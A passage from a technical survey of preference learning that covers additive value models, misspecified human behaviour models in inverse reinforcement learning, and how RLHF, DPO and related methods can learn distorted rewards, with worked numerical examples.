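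The decline was much smaller when every attribute had a fixed order of quality, as when a buyer always prefers a longer warranty. The difference between the auctions was then statistically significant for groups of three or more, or of two or more when prices fell in smaller steps. The example of the four pies suggests why a fixed order helps. When the pies' values were random, their average squared distance to the nearest additive function was 1/48. It falls to 1/240 if we keep only the cases in which adding a topping never lowers the value, so this restriction rules out many of the worst violations of additivity.

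Another experiment varied the number of groups while keeping the largest at five attributes. With a single group, so that all the attributes could interact, the additive auction was only 70% efficient. Even that is surprisingly high, because an additive function explains only about 4% of the variation in the buyer's values if five attributes have three levels each and every configuration has an independent random value. The auction presumably still reached 70% because competition between sellers favours configurations that are cheap to supply.

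Additive efficiency improved as the number of groups rose. Engel and Wellman say this is because values with many small groups are closer to additive. They are, in the sense that a smaller share of attribute pairs can interact. But if the groups don't overlap and interactions explain the same share of the variation in each group, interactions also explain that share of the total variation, however many groups there are. So the number of groups doesn't reliably measure the violation.

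A third experiment made the attributes within each group complements or substitutes. For complements, improving two attributes together is worth more than the sum of the separate improvements, and for substitutes it is worth less. The buyer's value u for a group, on a scale from 0 to 1, satisfied

1 + ku = (1 + kc₁u₁)(1 + kc₂u₂)…,

where uᵢ is the value of attribute i on the same scale, cᵢ is its weight, and k is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. As k rose above zero, the additive auction became less efficient. For substitutes, it performed well until k was extreme. Engel and Wellman conclude, very roughly, that an additive approximation may be a good idea when the only interactions are mild substitution.

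Much of this contrast may come from the scale of k, which has no upper limit but can't fall below −1. Replacing u with 1 − u, which measures how bad a configuration is, turns substitutes into complements and changes k to −k/(1 + k), but it doesn't change the distance to the nearest additive function. For two equally important yes/no attributes, that distance is as follows.

| k for complements | k for substitutes | Distance, as a share of the range |
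|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| 9 | −0.90 | 0.13 |
| 99 | −0.99 | 0.20 |

A violation as large as the one at k = 9 for complements therefore occurs at k = −0.9 for substitutes, near the end of the scale. Engel and Wellman say that the values of k have no clear quantitative meaning.

These experiments show that the additive auction gets worse as interactions grow, but they don't measure the loss as a function of the violation distance. Group size, the number of groups and k are only indirect measures of that distance. Durbach's three strengths of mixing are also too few to tell a smooth decline from a threshold. Averaging over many buyers could also hide thresholds, because the average will look smooth if each buyer's loss jumps at a different point. The results are therefore compatible with the loss curve calculated for the pies, where small violations cause no loss,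 but they do not confirm it.

Engel and Wellman believe that their method makes the additive model look better than it would in practice. They fitted the model by linear regression to the buyer's true values for 300 random configurations. In practice, no one knows those values, and an analyst would assume additivity to avoid asking for them. The analyst would ask about one attribute at a time, and a buyer for whom the attributes interact may have no consistent answer. For example, if the value of a faster drive depends on its capacity, the buyer can't say what speed is worth without knowing the capacity.

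The comparison also favours the GAI model because its auction is given the exact groups of attributes that interact. An analyst inferring those groups from noisy answers could choose the wrong ones. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of modelling the correct interactions, which is larger than the benefit to expect when the groups must be inferred.

### How many answers an additive function can reproduce

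An analyst with a real client can check whether any additive function agrees with all of the client's answers, but can't calculate the lost surplus. *Expressiveness and robustness measures for the evaluation of an additive value function* (Kadziński, Ghaderi and colleagues, 2017) uses the share of simulated cases where such a function exists to measure the model's expressiveness. It measures robustness by counting the pairs of options that every compatible function ranks the same way. The simulations vary the number of options, criteria and comparisons, along with the points that define the shape of each attribute's curve.

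Their main conclusion is that expressiveness and robustness conflict. A more flexible model can reproduce more sets of answers, but more functions then fit any one set, and those functions may rank the remaining options differently. Each added comparison can rule out functions but never bring any back, so robustness rises while the chance that any function fits all the answers falls.

Passing the check is weak evidence of additivity when there are few answers. Consider a weighted sum of ten attributes whose weights can be positive or negative. A standard counting result in geometry shows that, if the questions have no special relationship to one another, every possible set of answers to ten of them fits some choice of weights. By the same result, a client who answered 20 questions by tossing a coin would have an even chance of appearing to have perfectly additive preferences. With 40 questions,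 the chance would be about 1 in 1,900.

Failing the check can be just as misleading. A client whose preferences are exactly additive may fail a long interview, because a single mistaken answer can make the client's answers impossible to reproduce with an additive model. Since a client whose preferences are far from additive may also pass a short interview, the check does not measure the size of the violation.

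### When a false assumption helps

Structural assumptions reduce the number of answers a learner needs. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, measured this benefit when the assumptions are true. They simulated an investor choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $100,000. The investor's utility always rises with money, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The learner used between 400 and 5,000 noisy choices to estimate the utility of 50 amounts of money.

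Chen and Liu compared a learner given both of these facts with one given only the fact that utility rises and one given neither. They averaged the results over 30 runs. All the estimates converged towards the truth, but the learners with more structural information needed fewer answers. Limiting how steeply utility could rise made little difference, because Chen and Liu had set the limit too high.

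The answers in this experiment were unusually noisy. Under Chen and Liu's settings, the investor picks the better of two lotteries at most 52.5% of the time, even when one pays the top prize for certain and the other pays nothing. Structural information is especially valuable when each answer provides so little information, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a more consistent person.

Chen and Liu also fixed the learner's noise level at a tenth or ten times its true value. The error then barely changed between 50 and 5,000 answers. Their accuracy measure divides utility by the noise level, so the true figure for the top prize is 0.1. The two false settings fix it at 1 and 0.01 respectively, which more data cannot correct.

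A false assumption about the value function also reduces the effect of noise, but it moves the point to which the estimates converge. With few answers, the benefit can exceed the cost. Suppose a learner estimates values from n ratings, spread evenly over the options, with independent errors of variance s². If its model has p free numbers and the root-mean-square distance from the truth to the model class is d, the expected squared error of its estimates, averaged over the options, is

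d² + ps²/n.

The first term is the error caused by the false assumption, and it does not depend on n. The second is the effect of noise, which is smaller for simpler models and shrinks with more ratings.

The hotel guest from the earlier example has time for only two of three amenities, and the guest's values are at a squared distance of 0.0625 from the nearest additive function. An additive model has four free parameters, and an unrestricted model has eight, one for each possible hotel. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected squared errors are as follows.

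| Ratings | Additive model | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 80 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 800 | 0.064 | 0.003 |

The additive model is more accurate until the guest has rated every hotel twice, even though its assumption is false from the start. In general, a richer model that can represent the truth overtakes a simpler one when the number of ratings passes

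(extra free numbers) × s²/d².

Doubling the violation distance therefore makes this happen four times sooner.

The number of attributes matters even more. With ten yes/no amenities and the same noise and violation distance, an unrestricted model has 1,013 more free parameters than an additive one and would need about 4,050 ratings to overtake it. If the amenities interact only in pairs, a model that includes every pair has 45 more parameters than the additive one and needs about 180 ratings. An analyst worried about interactions should therefore try a model with a few plausible ones before switching to an unrestricted one.

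The unrestricted model's greater accuracy would not help this guest choose a better hotel, though, however many ratings the guest gives. The additive model already ranks the hotel with all three amenities first, and no hotel is better.

The auctions show a similar trade-off, with bidding rounds in place of ratings. When each attribute had a fixed order of quality, the additive auction took about 480 rounds on average with six attributes and 550 with 19. The number of rounds in the GAI auction grew exponentially with the size of the largest group. Larger price steps shorten either auction but make it less accurate, so Engel and Wellman could compare the two at equal numbers of rounds. The GAI auction was usually better. The additive auction was better only when there were fewer than about 200 rounds and every attribute had a fixed order of quality, the case where additivity does the least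 harm.

A false assumption of monotonicity can help in the same way. Suppose someone likes coffee with two spoonfuls of sugar 0.5 points less than coffee with one, and rates each several times with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A learner that assumes more sugar is never worse gives both coffees the same value whenever the sweeter one has the lower average rating. With up to five ratings of each coffee, the learner's estimate of the difference has a smaller expected squared error than the difference between the average ratings. With six or more, the difference between the averages is more accurate.

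The false assumption of monotonicity makes the estimated difference more accurate but leads to worse choices. With five ratings of each coffee, a learner that picks the one with the higher average is right 79% of the time. The learner that assumes monotonicity picks two spoonfuls whenever the ratings seem to rise and chooses at random otherwise, so it is right only 39% of the time.

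## What if the model of how people choose is wrong?

A learner can also infer values from what people do, without asking them any questions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of someone's actions over many steps, such as a driver's steering or a walker's route, and looks for the reward function that best explains them. For this it needs a behavioural model that predicts a policy from each possible reward function. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to

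e^(β · Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect if they take action a and act optimally afterwards. The temperature parameter β determines how reliably they pick the better action. For a single choice between two options with β = 1, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

People depart from the formula when, for example, they give too little weight to the future, misjudge how a vehicle will respond or overlook some of their options. A learner that ignores these departures may infer the wrong reward function even if the right one is in its class, and adding interactions between attributes will not help. Since no behavioural model is exactly right, a designer needs to know whether a nearly correct one leads to a nearly correct reward function.

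### Strong preferences amplify small errors

Even in pairwise comparisons, a small error in one probability can produce a large error in another, because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose people choose k over j 1% of the time. If they choose i over k 99% of the time, the model implies that they choose i over j 50% of the time. If they choose i over k 99.9% of the time, the implied figure is about 91%, which is 41 percentage points higher.

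For small changes, the amplification factor is

P(i over j) · P(j over i) / [P(i over k) · P(k over i)].

This is 1 when all the choices are even, but 25 when people choose i over k 99% of the time and are evenly split between i and j. The learner also needs a lot of data to tell 99% from 99.9%. The chance that k wins none of 100 comparisons with i is 37% if people choose i 99% of the time, and 90% if they choose it 99.9% of the time.

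A small error in the behavioural model can therefore cause a much larger error in the learned preferences. Suppose a person would choose i over k 99.9% of the time, j over k 99% of the time and i over j 91% of the time, but answers one question in a hundred at random. The first two frequencies become 99.4% and 98.5%. Without accounting for the random answers, the learner infers from these frequencies that the person chooses i over j only 72% of the time. Asking about i and j directly would still give 91%.

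### A bound on the reward error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how large such errors can become in IRL. The reward function has true parameters θ\*, and θ̃ is their maximum-likelihood estimate under the assumed behavioural model. The reward error is the squared distance between θ̃ and θ\*. The error in the behavioural model is the KL divergence from the person's true action probabilities to those the model predicts for the same reward function.

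Hong and colleagues' first theorem is a negative result about continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any data set, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward function, but whose reward parameters are far from the estimate.

In the paper's example, a person chooses a single action a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). The best action is near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. When θ is below 0.001, the probability density of the person's actions in a tiny interval around 1 is a billion times higher than the model predicts. If such a person chooses a = 1, the learner infers that θ is about 1, although it is close to 0. Narrowing the interval reduces the KL divergence between the person's actual behavior and the model, but the reward error stays close to the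 maximum.

Hong and colleagues consider this construction unlikely in practice, because the person's habit has to match the exact actions in the data. The numbers support them. If the divergence is 0.01, the person chooses an action in the interval only about once in 2,000 times. The observed action has the highest density, but the person would almost never produce a data set made up of such actions. (The theorem puts the squared error above half the largest possible squared distance between two parameter values. The constant should be a quarter, since an estimate in the middle of an interval is never further from the truth than half the interval's length.)

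Their second theorem is positive. If both the true and the assumed behavioural models satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, then

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π\*(·|s; θ\*) ‖ π̃(·|s; θ\*))].

Here π\* is the person's true policy and π̃ is the assumed one. The average on the right weights each state s by how often the person visits it. Strong log-concavity means the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere with curvature at least c.

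With unlimited data, the proof takes three lines. Let D(θ) be the average divergence from the person's behaviour to the model's predictions under θ. The learner picks the θ̃ that minimises D, and the curvature condition gives

D(θ\*) ≥ D(θ̃) + (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖².

Since D(θ̃) can't be negative, the squared error is at most (2/c) · D(θ\*). The published proof instead discards a term as if it were a KL divergence, which it isn't. The argument above doesn't need that step. Hong and colleagues also assume that θ\* is the unique best fit to the data under the true behavioural model, which removes sampling error.

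The bound's usefulness depends on c. For a choice between two options that differ in value by θ, c is the smallest value of σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) over the range of θ the learner allows. The factor 2/c is 42 if choice probabilities go up to 95%, and about 2,000 if they go up to 99.9%. Strong preferences amplify the error here too. If someone's values imply that they choose an option 99.9% of the time, but they choose it only 99% of the time, their choices diverge from the model by 0.014 and the learner underestimates the difference in value by 2.3. Near an even split, the same divergence causes an error of only 0.34.

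Strong log-concavity is also hard to satisfy. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up from the centre is the best action for low and high values of θ but not for those in between. And if θ has several components, a single choice between two options cannot satisfy the condition, because it carries no information about some combinations of those components. But the proof only requires the condition to hold on average over the data, so a sufficiently varied set of choices can still satisfy it.

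For two common biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence itself. The discount rate γ is the weight a person gives to a reward one step later. If the person uses γ\* and the learner assumes γ̃, the average divergence is at most

2|A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)],

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. They prove a similar bound for people who misjudge the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. Both bounds go to zero with the size of the bias, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the first allows a divergence of 500.

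### Gridworlds, lunar landings and ten people

Hong and colleagues then measured the reward error in simulations. They first used three 8-by-4 grids, where an agent can head past squares of lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint. The waypoint has a reward of 1 and the goal has a reward of 3. The learner must infer the goal's reward from a range of 1 to 4. The agent moves in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too often. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. As each bias grew, both the divergence and the reward error increased, and when the divergence was small, so was the reward error.

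The second environment was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the player's actions. Hong and colleagues simulated players with a false idea of how strongly the engines accelerate the craft and players who had not finished learning the game. The reward error again rose smoothly with the divergence.

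For the last test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers began with a learner that assumed near-optimal play and gradually mixed the imitation policy into its behavioural model. As the model approached the human policy, the reward error shrank. They also kept the model fixed at optimal play while making the demonstrator steadily more human, and again found that the error was smaller when the model was closer to the demonstrator.

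These results suggest that ordinary biases are unlikely to cause a sudden failure. But the tests were easier because each had only one unknown number, with a limited range, so the learner could not use an unusual reward function to explain a bias. The human test also pooled ten people into one policy and examined only one path between that policy and optimal play, with a perfect model at one end.

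### The worst case over all reward functions

Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They let the reward function be any function of the state, the action and the next state, and they measure errors by STARC distance, where 1 means that two reward functions rank policies in opposite order.

Let f be the behavioural model the learner assumes and g the one the person follows. A person with reward function R₂ produces the policy g(R₂), and a learner with unlimited data returns some reward function R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R₂). Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if every such R₁ is within ε of R₂. They also require that the learner be accurate to within ε when f is correct, that f be able to produce every policy that g produces, and that f and g differ.

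A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is provably robust to misspecification exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of their own. Except in the simplest possible environment, a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification when ε is small, because reward functions that rank policies differently can have the same optimal policy.

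Their next theorem covers people whose policies are always close to the model's predictions. If any reward function is allowed, no continuous behavioural model is ε-robust to all such small perturbations, for any ε below 1. The proof uses people who are almost indifferent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who values a over b by 0.01 chooses a 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% for someone who values b over a by the same amount. A shift of half a percentage point in behaviour therefore reverses the inferred ranking.

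Requiring reward functions to have a minimum size does not solve this, because a large function can still express almost no preference, for instance by giving one action 100 and another 100.01. Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge in a longer version of the work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the proof only shows a problem for reward functions very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. Reversing a nearly indifferent person's ranking also does them very little harm. The STARC metric does not show this because it measures loss relative to the person's own range of values.

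Boltzmann rationality is robust again if the learner can assume that preferences are neither extremely weak nor extremely strong. Small enough perturbations then cause only small STARC errors, because the Boltzmann policy changes continuously with the reward function and differs between any two reward functions that rank policies differently. The upper limit on preference strength is necessary because policies hardly change once preferences are strong, as in the comparison of 99% with 99.9%.

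Skalse and Abate also consider a learner with the right type of model but a wrong parameter. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next. The same is true of any error in the dynamics. They illustrate the result about dynamics with a grid on which someone who tries to move right actually moves right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, so the person behaves the same way under both. But if the learner wrongly assumes that every move goes as intended, the first set of rewards favours moving right and the second penalises it.

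A wrong temperature, by contrast, doesn't change the ranking of policies. If the learner assumes that β is twice its true value, it infers rewards that are all half as large.

### How both results can be true of the discount rate

According to Hong and colleagues, a small error in the discount rate causes a small error in the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, it can cause a very large one. Suppose someone decides every Friday whether to go out. An evening out gives pleasure a that night and a hangover that costs h the next day, while staying in is worth 0. With a discount rate of γ, going out is worth

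a − γh.

This person is impatient and acts with γ = 0.9. The learner assumes γ = 0.95, which we also treat as the right value for judging what is good for the person.

Let a and h both be 10. The person acts as if going out were worth 10 − 9 = 1 and so goes out 73% of the time. Given a = 10, the learner solves 10 − 0.95h = 1 and infers a hangover cost of 9.47 instead of 10. This error is 5.3% of h, and it shrinks smoothly to zero as the assumed discount rate approaches the one the person uses. The learner still recommends going out, which is the right decision because going out is worth 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 at the correct rate of 0.95.

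Now let a be 91 and h be 100. The person acts as if going out were worth 91 − 90 = 1, so their behaviour is the same as before. At the correct rate, going out is worth 91 − 95 = −4, so they should stay in. Every reward function that fits the behaviour under the learner's model makes going out worth 1. The learner therefore gets the ranking backwards, which gives a STARC distance of 1.

For anyone who goes out 73% of the time, the true value of going out is 1 − 0.05h, which is negative if the hangover penalty h exceeds 20. If the learner had assumed a discount rate of 0.901, h would have to exceed 1,000 for the value to be negative. So however small the error in the discount rate, some reward function will mislead the learner. But the smaller the error, the larger the pleasure and the hangover penalty must be, and they must still almost cancel out.

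Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by fixing the family of reward functions. In their grids, the waypoint is always worth 1 and the goal at most 4, so two enormous rewards can't offset each other. Skalse and Abate instead allow every reward function and report the worst case.

The choice of distance also matters, because a small parameter error doesn't guarantee the right ranking when two options are close. Even if the learner knows that the evening is worth 91, it infers a hangover cost of 94.7 instead of 100. The parameter error is still only 5.3%, but the recommendation is wrong. The wrong temperature can cause a parameter error without changing the ranking. If the learner knows that a is 10 and assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1, it infers a hangover cost of 10.6 even with the right discount rate, but it still ranks going out first.

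The decision loss is more regular than either measure. When the learner wrongly recommends going out, the person loses less than the error in the discount rate times h, the size of the hangover penalty. If h is at most 20, the loss is below 1 when the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.95, and below 0.02 when it assumes 0.901. A designer who can limit the size of the rewards in advance therefore has some protection against a slightly wrong discount rate. A large neural network can represent almost any reward function, so any such protection would depend on which functions training tends to find.

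Skalse and Abate object that parameter distance is a poor guide to how reward functions rank policies, that the best-fitting reward function is usually not unique, and that Hong and colleagues leave strong log-concavity mostly unexamined. The example supports the first objection, and the second is true of any learner that must infer both a and h. The third is a little harsh, given the counterexample on the grid, but Hong and colleagues do not establish how often strong log-concavity holds. The longer paper by Skalse and Abate repeats the objections. Its suggestions for further work include restricting the set of reward functions or assigning probabilities to them, which would bring the two analyses closer together.

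Hong and colleagues already agree with Skalse and Abate that a learned reward function can fail in a new environment. Hong and colleagues measure parameters instead of performance because a small disagreement between reward functions can cause a large loss in some new environments. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard behavioural models cannot guarantee a good reward function for every new environment, even when those models are correct.

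### Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy is a more serious error than getting a parameter slightly wrong. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. The simulations used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions. The learner began with a prior over these functions and updated it on the person's actions. Its result was scored by log loss, which is high when the learner gives the true reward function a low probability.

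When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality, it often did worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. In one example of this, on a small grid, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because the larger one is beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes the person considered both concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. More observations of the same kind only make it more confident in this conclusion.

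The learner could avoid this with an imperfect model. In many cases, it did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it assumed the wrong one of two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount rate and a plan that stops after a fixed number of steps. This fits the analysis of the discount rate, because each unknown reward in the random environments had only four possible values, so the learner could not choose a reward function with huge offsetting terms.

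Chan and colleagues found that a bias can even help a learner that models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so their actions gave the learner almost no information (0.004 on a scale where 1.39 would identify the reward function). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed more (0.70), because those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake.

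Real people probably have several biases at once, and the learner doesn't know which ones. It is hard to learn the biases from the same behaviour as the rewards, because the same actions fit both someone who competently pursues a goal and someone who pursues the opposite goal but always picks the worst action. Skalse and Abate cite an impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that a learner that prefers the simplest combination of reward function and behavioural model will always face degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but get the values wrong.

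### Options the person never considered

Boltzmann rationality also requires the learner to know what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper, larger packet. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

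Suppose the learner considers two possibilities: the shopper values the cheap packet 2 points above the flashy one, or 2 points below it. Each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds in favour of the second possibility, which is wrong, by e² ≈ 7.4, and three purchases multiply them by about 400. With the correct choice set, the purchases would not change the odds, because the shopper saw only one packet. This behavioural model is badly wrong by the measure of Hong and colleagues. If the shopper prefers the cheap packet, the model assigns a probability of only 12% to a flashy purchase that is certain, a divergence of 2.1.

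Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by whether the learner assumes too few options, too many or a partly different set, and by whether the best option was really available to the person. They prove that the expected regret, meaning the reward lost compared with a learner that knows the true set, can be zero. This happens when the person would choose the same option from either of two sets, and the learner is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. One mistake then gains as much reward as the other loses, which is possible because a false assumption sometimes makes the learner more confident in the right answer. A designer can't count on this symmetry, though, since a learner that lists every possible option will tend to include options that people overlook.

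In simulations on four grids, Freedman and colleagues generated 24 random pairs of choice sets for each class of error, with one set for the person and one for the learner. The median regret was zero in every class, so the errors usually didn't change the learner's policy enough to matter. The worst results came when each set contained options that the other lacked and the best option was only in the learner's set. In that class, regret could be ten times the maximum in the two most similar classes. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's set, and the learner infers nearly the opposite of what the person wants.

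If the person picks an option missing from the learner's choice set, the learner can detect that the set is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues study errors that cannot be detected this way. In their most realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people may understand the word "goal" to mean the end of the task. Every such route crossed lava, but the learner's choice set also included avoiding the lava and never reaching the goal. The learner therefore wrongly treated the crossing as evidence about how much the person minded lava, and its policy did substantially worse than with the correct choice set.

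## What happens when a policy is optimised on the misfitted model?

A recommender uses its learned model to rank existing options, but a chatbot developer uses the learned reward to decide which responses the chatbot will produce. An error in the reward can therefore change the chatbot's behaviour.

In the first two steps of RLHF, people compare responses and the developer fits a reward model r to their choices. In the third, the developer tunes the language model to maximise

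(average of r under π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the tuned policy, π_ref is the policy before tuning, and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. As in Kallus's formula, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/λ), so a smaller λ concentrates it more on the highest-scoring responses. DPO trains toward the same policy.

The third step favours responses that the reward model overrates. If 100 responses are equally good and their scores contain independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response is overrated by 2.5 on average. A penalty limits this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normally distributed under π_ref, with variances t² and s². Tuning then raises the average score by (t² + s²)/λ but the average true value by only t²/λ, so half the apparent improvement is error when the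 two variances are equal.

A false structural assumption can cause large errors on responses that were rare in training, such as the café's pie with both toppings. If those responses score well, tuning makes them common. The 2ε bound doesn't help unless the reward is also accurate on them.

### Near-duplicates in the training questions

When people choose from three or more responses, the standard reward model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. Xu and colleagues show how this assumption can reverse the learned reward. In their pet example, suppose 60% of people prefer cats, 40% prefer dogs, and cat lovers don't care whether a message says "cat" or "feline". When offered all three words, people choose "cat" 30% of the time, "feline" 30% and "dog" 40%. The model can match these frequencies only by giving "dog" a reward that is ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 higher than the others. Tuning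 then favours "dog", although most people prefer either of the other words. If people had chosen between only "dog" and "cat", the model would have learned the right order.

Xu and colleagues generalise this to questions with k messages drawn from the original language model. Each message is of one of two kinds, and a share ζ of the messages are of the popular kind. In questions that contain both kinds, the average share of popular messages is

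F = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ).

A model with equal rewards predicts that people choose a popular message with frequency F. If the share of people who prefer the popular kind is above one half but below F, the model has to give that kind a lower reward to fit the choices.

For pairs, F is one half, so the majority's preference wins. At ζ = 0.8, F is 0.60 for three messages and 0.66 for four, so a 60% majority loses once each question has four messages. With three or more messages, F also rises with ζ. A language model that already gives mostly popular answers is therefore more likely to learn the wrong reward, because those answers compete with one another. Xu and colleagues call such effects perverse incentives. In their simulations with ζ = 0.8 and a 60% majority, RLHF and DPO learned to produce the popular kind of message when trained on pairs and the unpopular kind when trained on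 larger sets.

How abruptly the policy changes depends on λ. In the three-word example, let p be the share of people who prefer cats, and suppose the tuned model chooses between "cat" and "dog", which were equally likely before tuning. The table gives the probability that it answers "cat".

| p | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 38% | 1% | 0% |
| 60% | 43% | 5% | 0% |
| 65% | 48% | 32% | 0% |
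| 70% | 54% | 82% | 100% |
| 75% | 60% | 98% | 100% |

The learned reward changes smoothly with p and switches sign at two thirds. The policy also changes smoothly if the penalty is strong, but flips from one answer to the other if it is weak. Xu and colleagues can prove that the flip is complete because the penalty in their set-up becomes negligible as the amount of data grows.

RLHF and DPO have this problem only when people choose from more than two responses, but two other methods can fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to make the model produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and uses the log-probability of a message as its reward. If 60% of people prefer the first kind, each message of that kind must be 1.5 times as likely as each message of the second kind. If there are 10 ways to word the first answer and 100 ways to word the second, the first gets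 only 15/115 = 13% of the total probability. Sequence likelihood calibration, which trains the model to make the chosen message more probable than the rejected one by a fixed ratio, has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long answers, since a long answer can be worded in more ways.

Xu and colleagues also tested reward models based on a small PaLM 2 language model, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-4, as the annotator, chose the more informative GPT-4 responses about 70% of the time and the shorter GPT-3.5 responses otherwise. When each training question paired one response from each source, the reward model predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. When each question had three GPT-4 responses and one GPT-3.5 response, accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%. This matches the theory, because three GPT-4 responses that share 70% of the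 choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 response. They used only one prompt and no human annotators in this test, but they report similar results for other prompts.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting a choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices. The obvious conversion is to record the chosen response as beating each of the others. This doesn't help here, because choosing a GPT-4 response adds one win over GPT-3.5, while choosing the GPT-3.5 response adds three wins over GPT-4. On average, GPT-3.5 gets 0.9 wins per question and GPT-4 gets 0.7. Asking annotators to rank all four responses would solve the problem if those who like informative answers put all three GPT-4 responses first.

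### Annotators who disagree

Using only pairs avoids the problem with near-duplicates, but pooling people who disagree can also violate the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but half assign values of 4, 0 and 0 to options a, b and c, and the other half assign 4, 4 and 0. The first group chooses a over b 98% of the time and splits evenly between b and c, while the second splits evenly between a and b and chooses b over c 98% of the time. In the pooled data, a beats b 74% of the time, and b beats c 74% of the time. Given these two rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a beats c 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%, because both groups strongly prefer a to c.

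If the data contain the same number of comparisons for each pair, the projection predicts 0.79, 0.79 and 0.93. It still ranks the options correctly, so a policy that maximises the learned reward chooses a, the best option.

Pooling does more harm when some people care much more than others. Suppose a fifth of the annotators value *a* 4 points above *b*, and the rest value *b* 0.6 points above *a*. On average, *a* is worth 0.32 points more, but the annotators choose it only 48% of the time, because even a very strong preference cannot make someone choose an option more than 100% of the time. RLHF therefore favours *b*. If the minority valued *a* 10 points above *b*, the average loss from choosing *b* would be 1.52, but the annotators would still choose *a* 48% of the time.

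A Bradley–Terry model fits these two-option data perfectly, so the violation distance of the pooled choice probabilities is zero, yet the loss can be arbitrarily large. The comparison assumes that the developer wants a high average utility and that the two groups' values are on a common scale. A developer who wants to follow the majority would consider b the right answer.

### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how large this loss can be. It puts each user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that the user chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The choice strength β measures how consistently users pick the option they prefer. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method finds with unlimited data, in the worst case over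 all populations.

If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with differences in utility, pooled frequencies would reveal the average difference exactly. But the logistic curve is steepest at zero, so many weak preferences can outweigh a few strong ones. The slope of the curve at zero, divided by its average slope up to the largest possible difference, is

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

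Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below D if each user answers one question. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It searches for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, so it needs a choice probability for each pair of responses but no scores.

For RLHF, the distortion is at most D² if there is no limit on how far the policy can move from π_ref. For large β, it is at least about β, roughly twice the figure for Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis, which treats each prompt separately.

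| β | Choice of an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper bound for unrestricted RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
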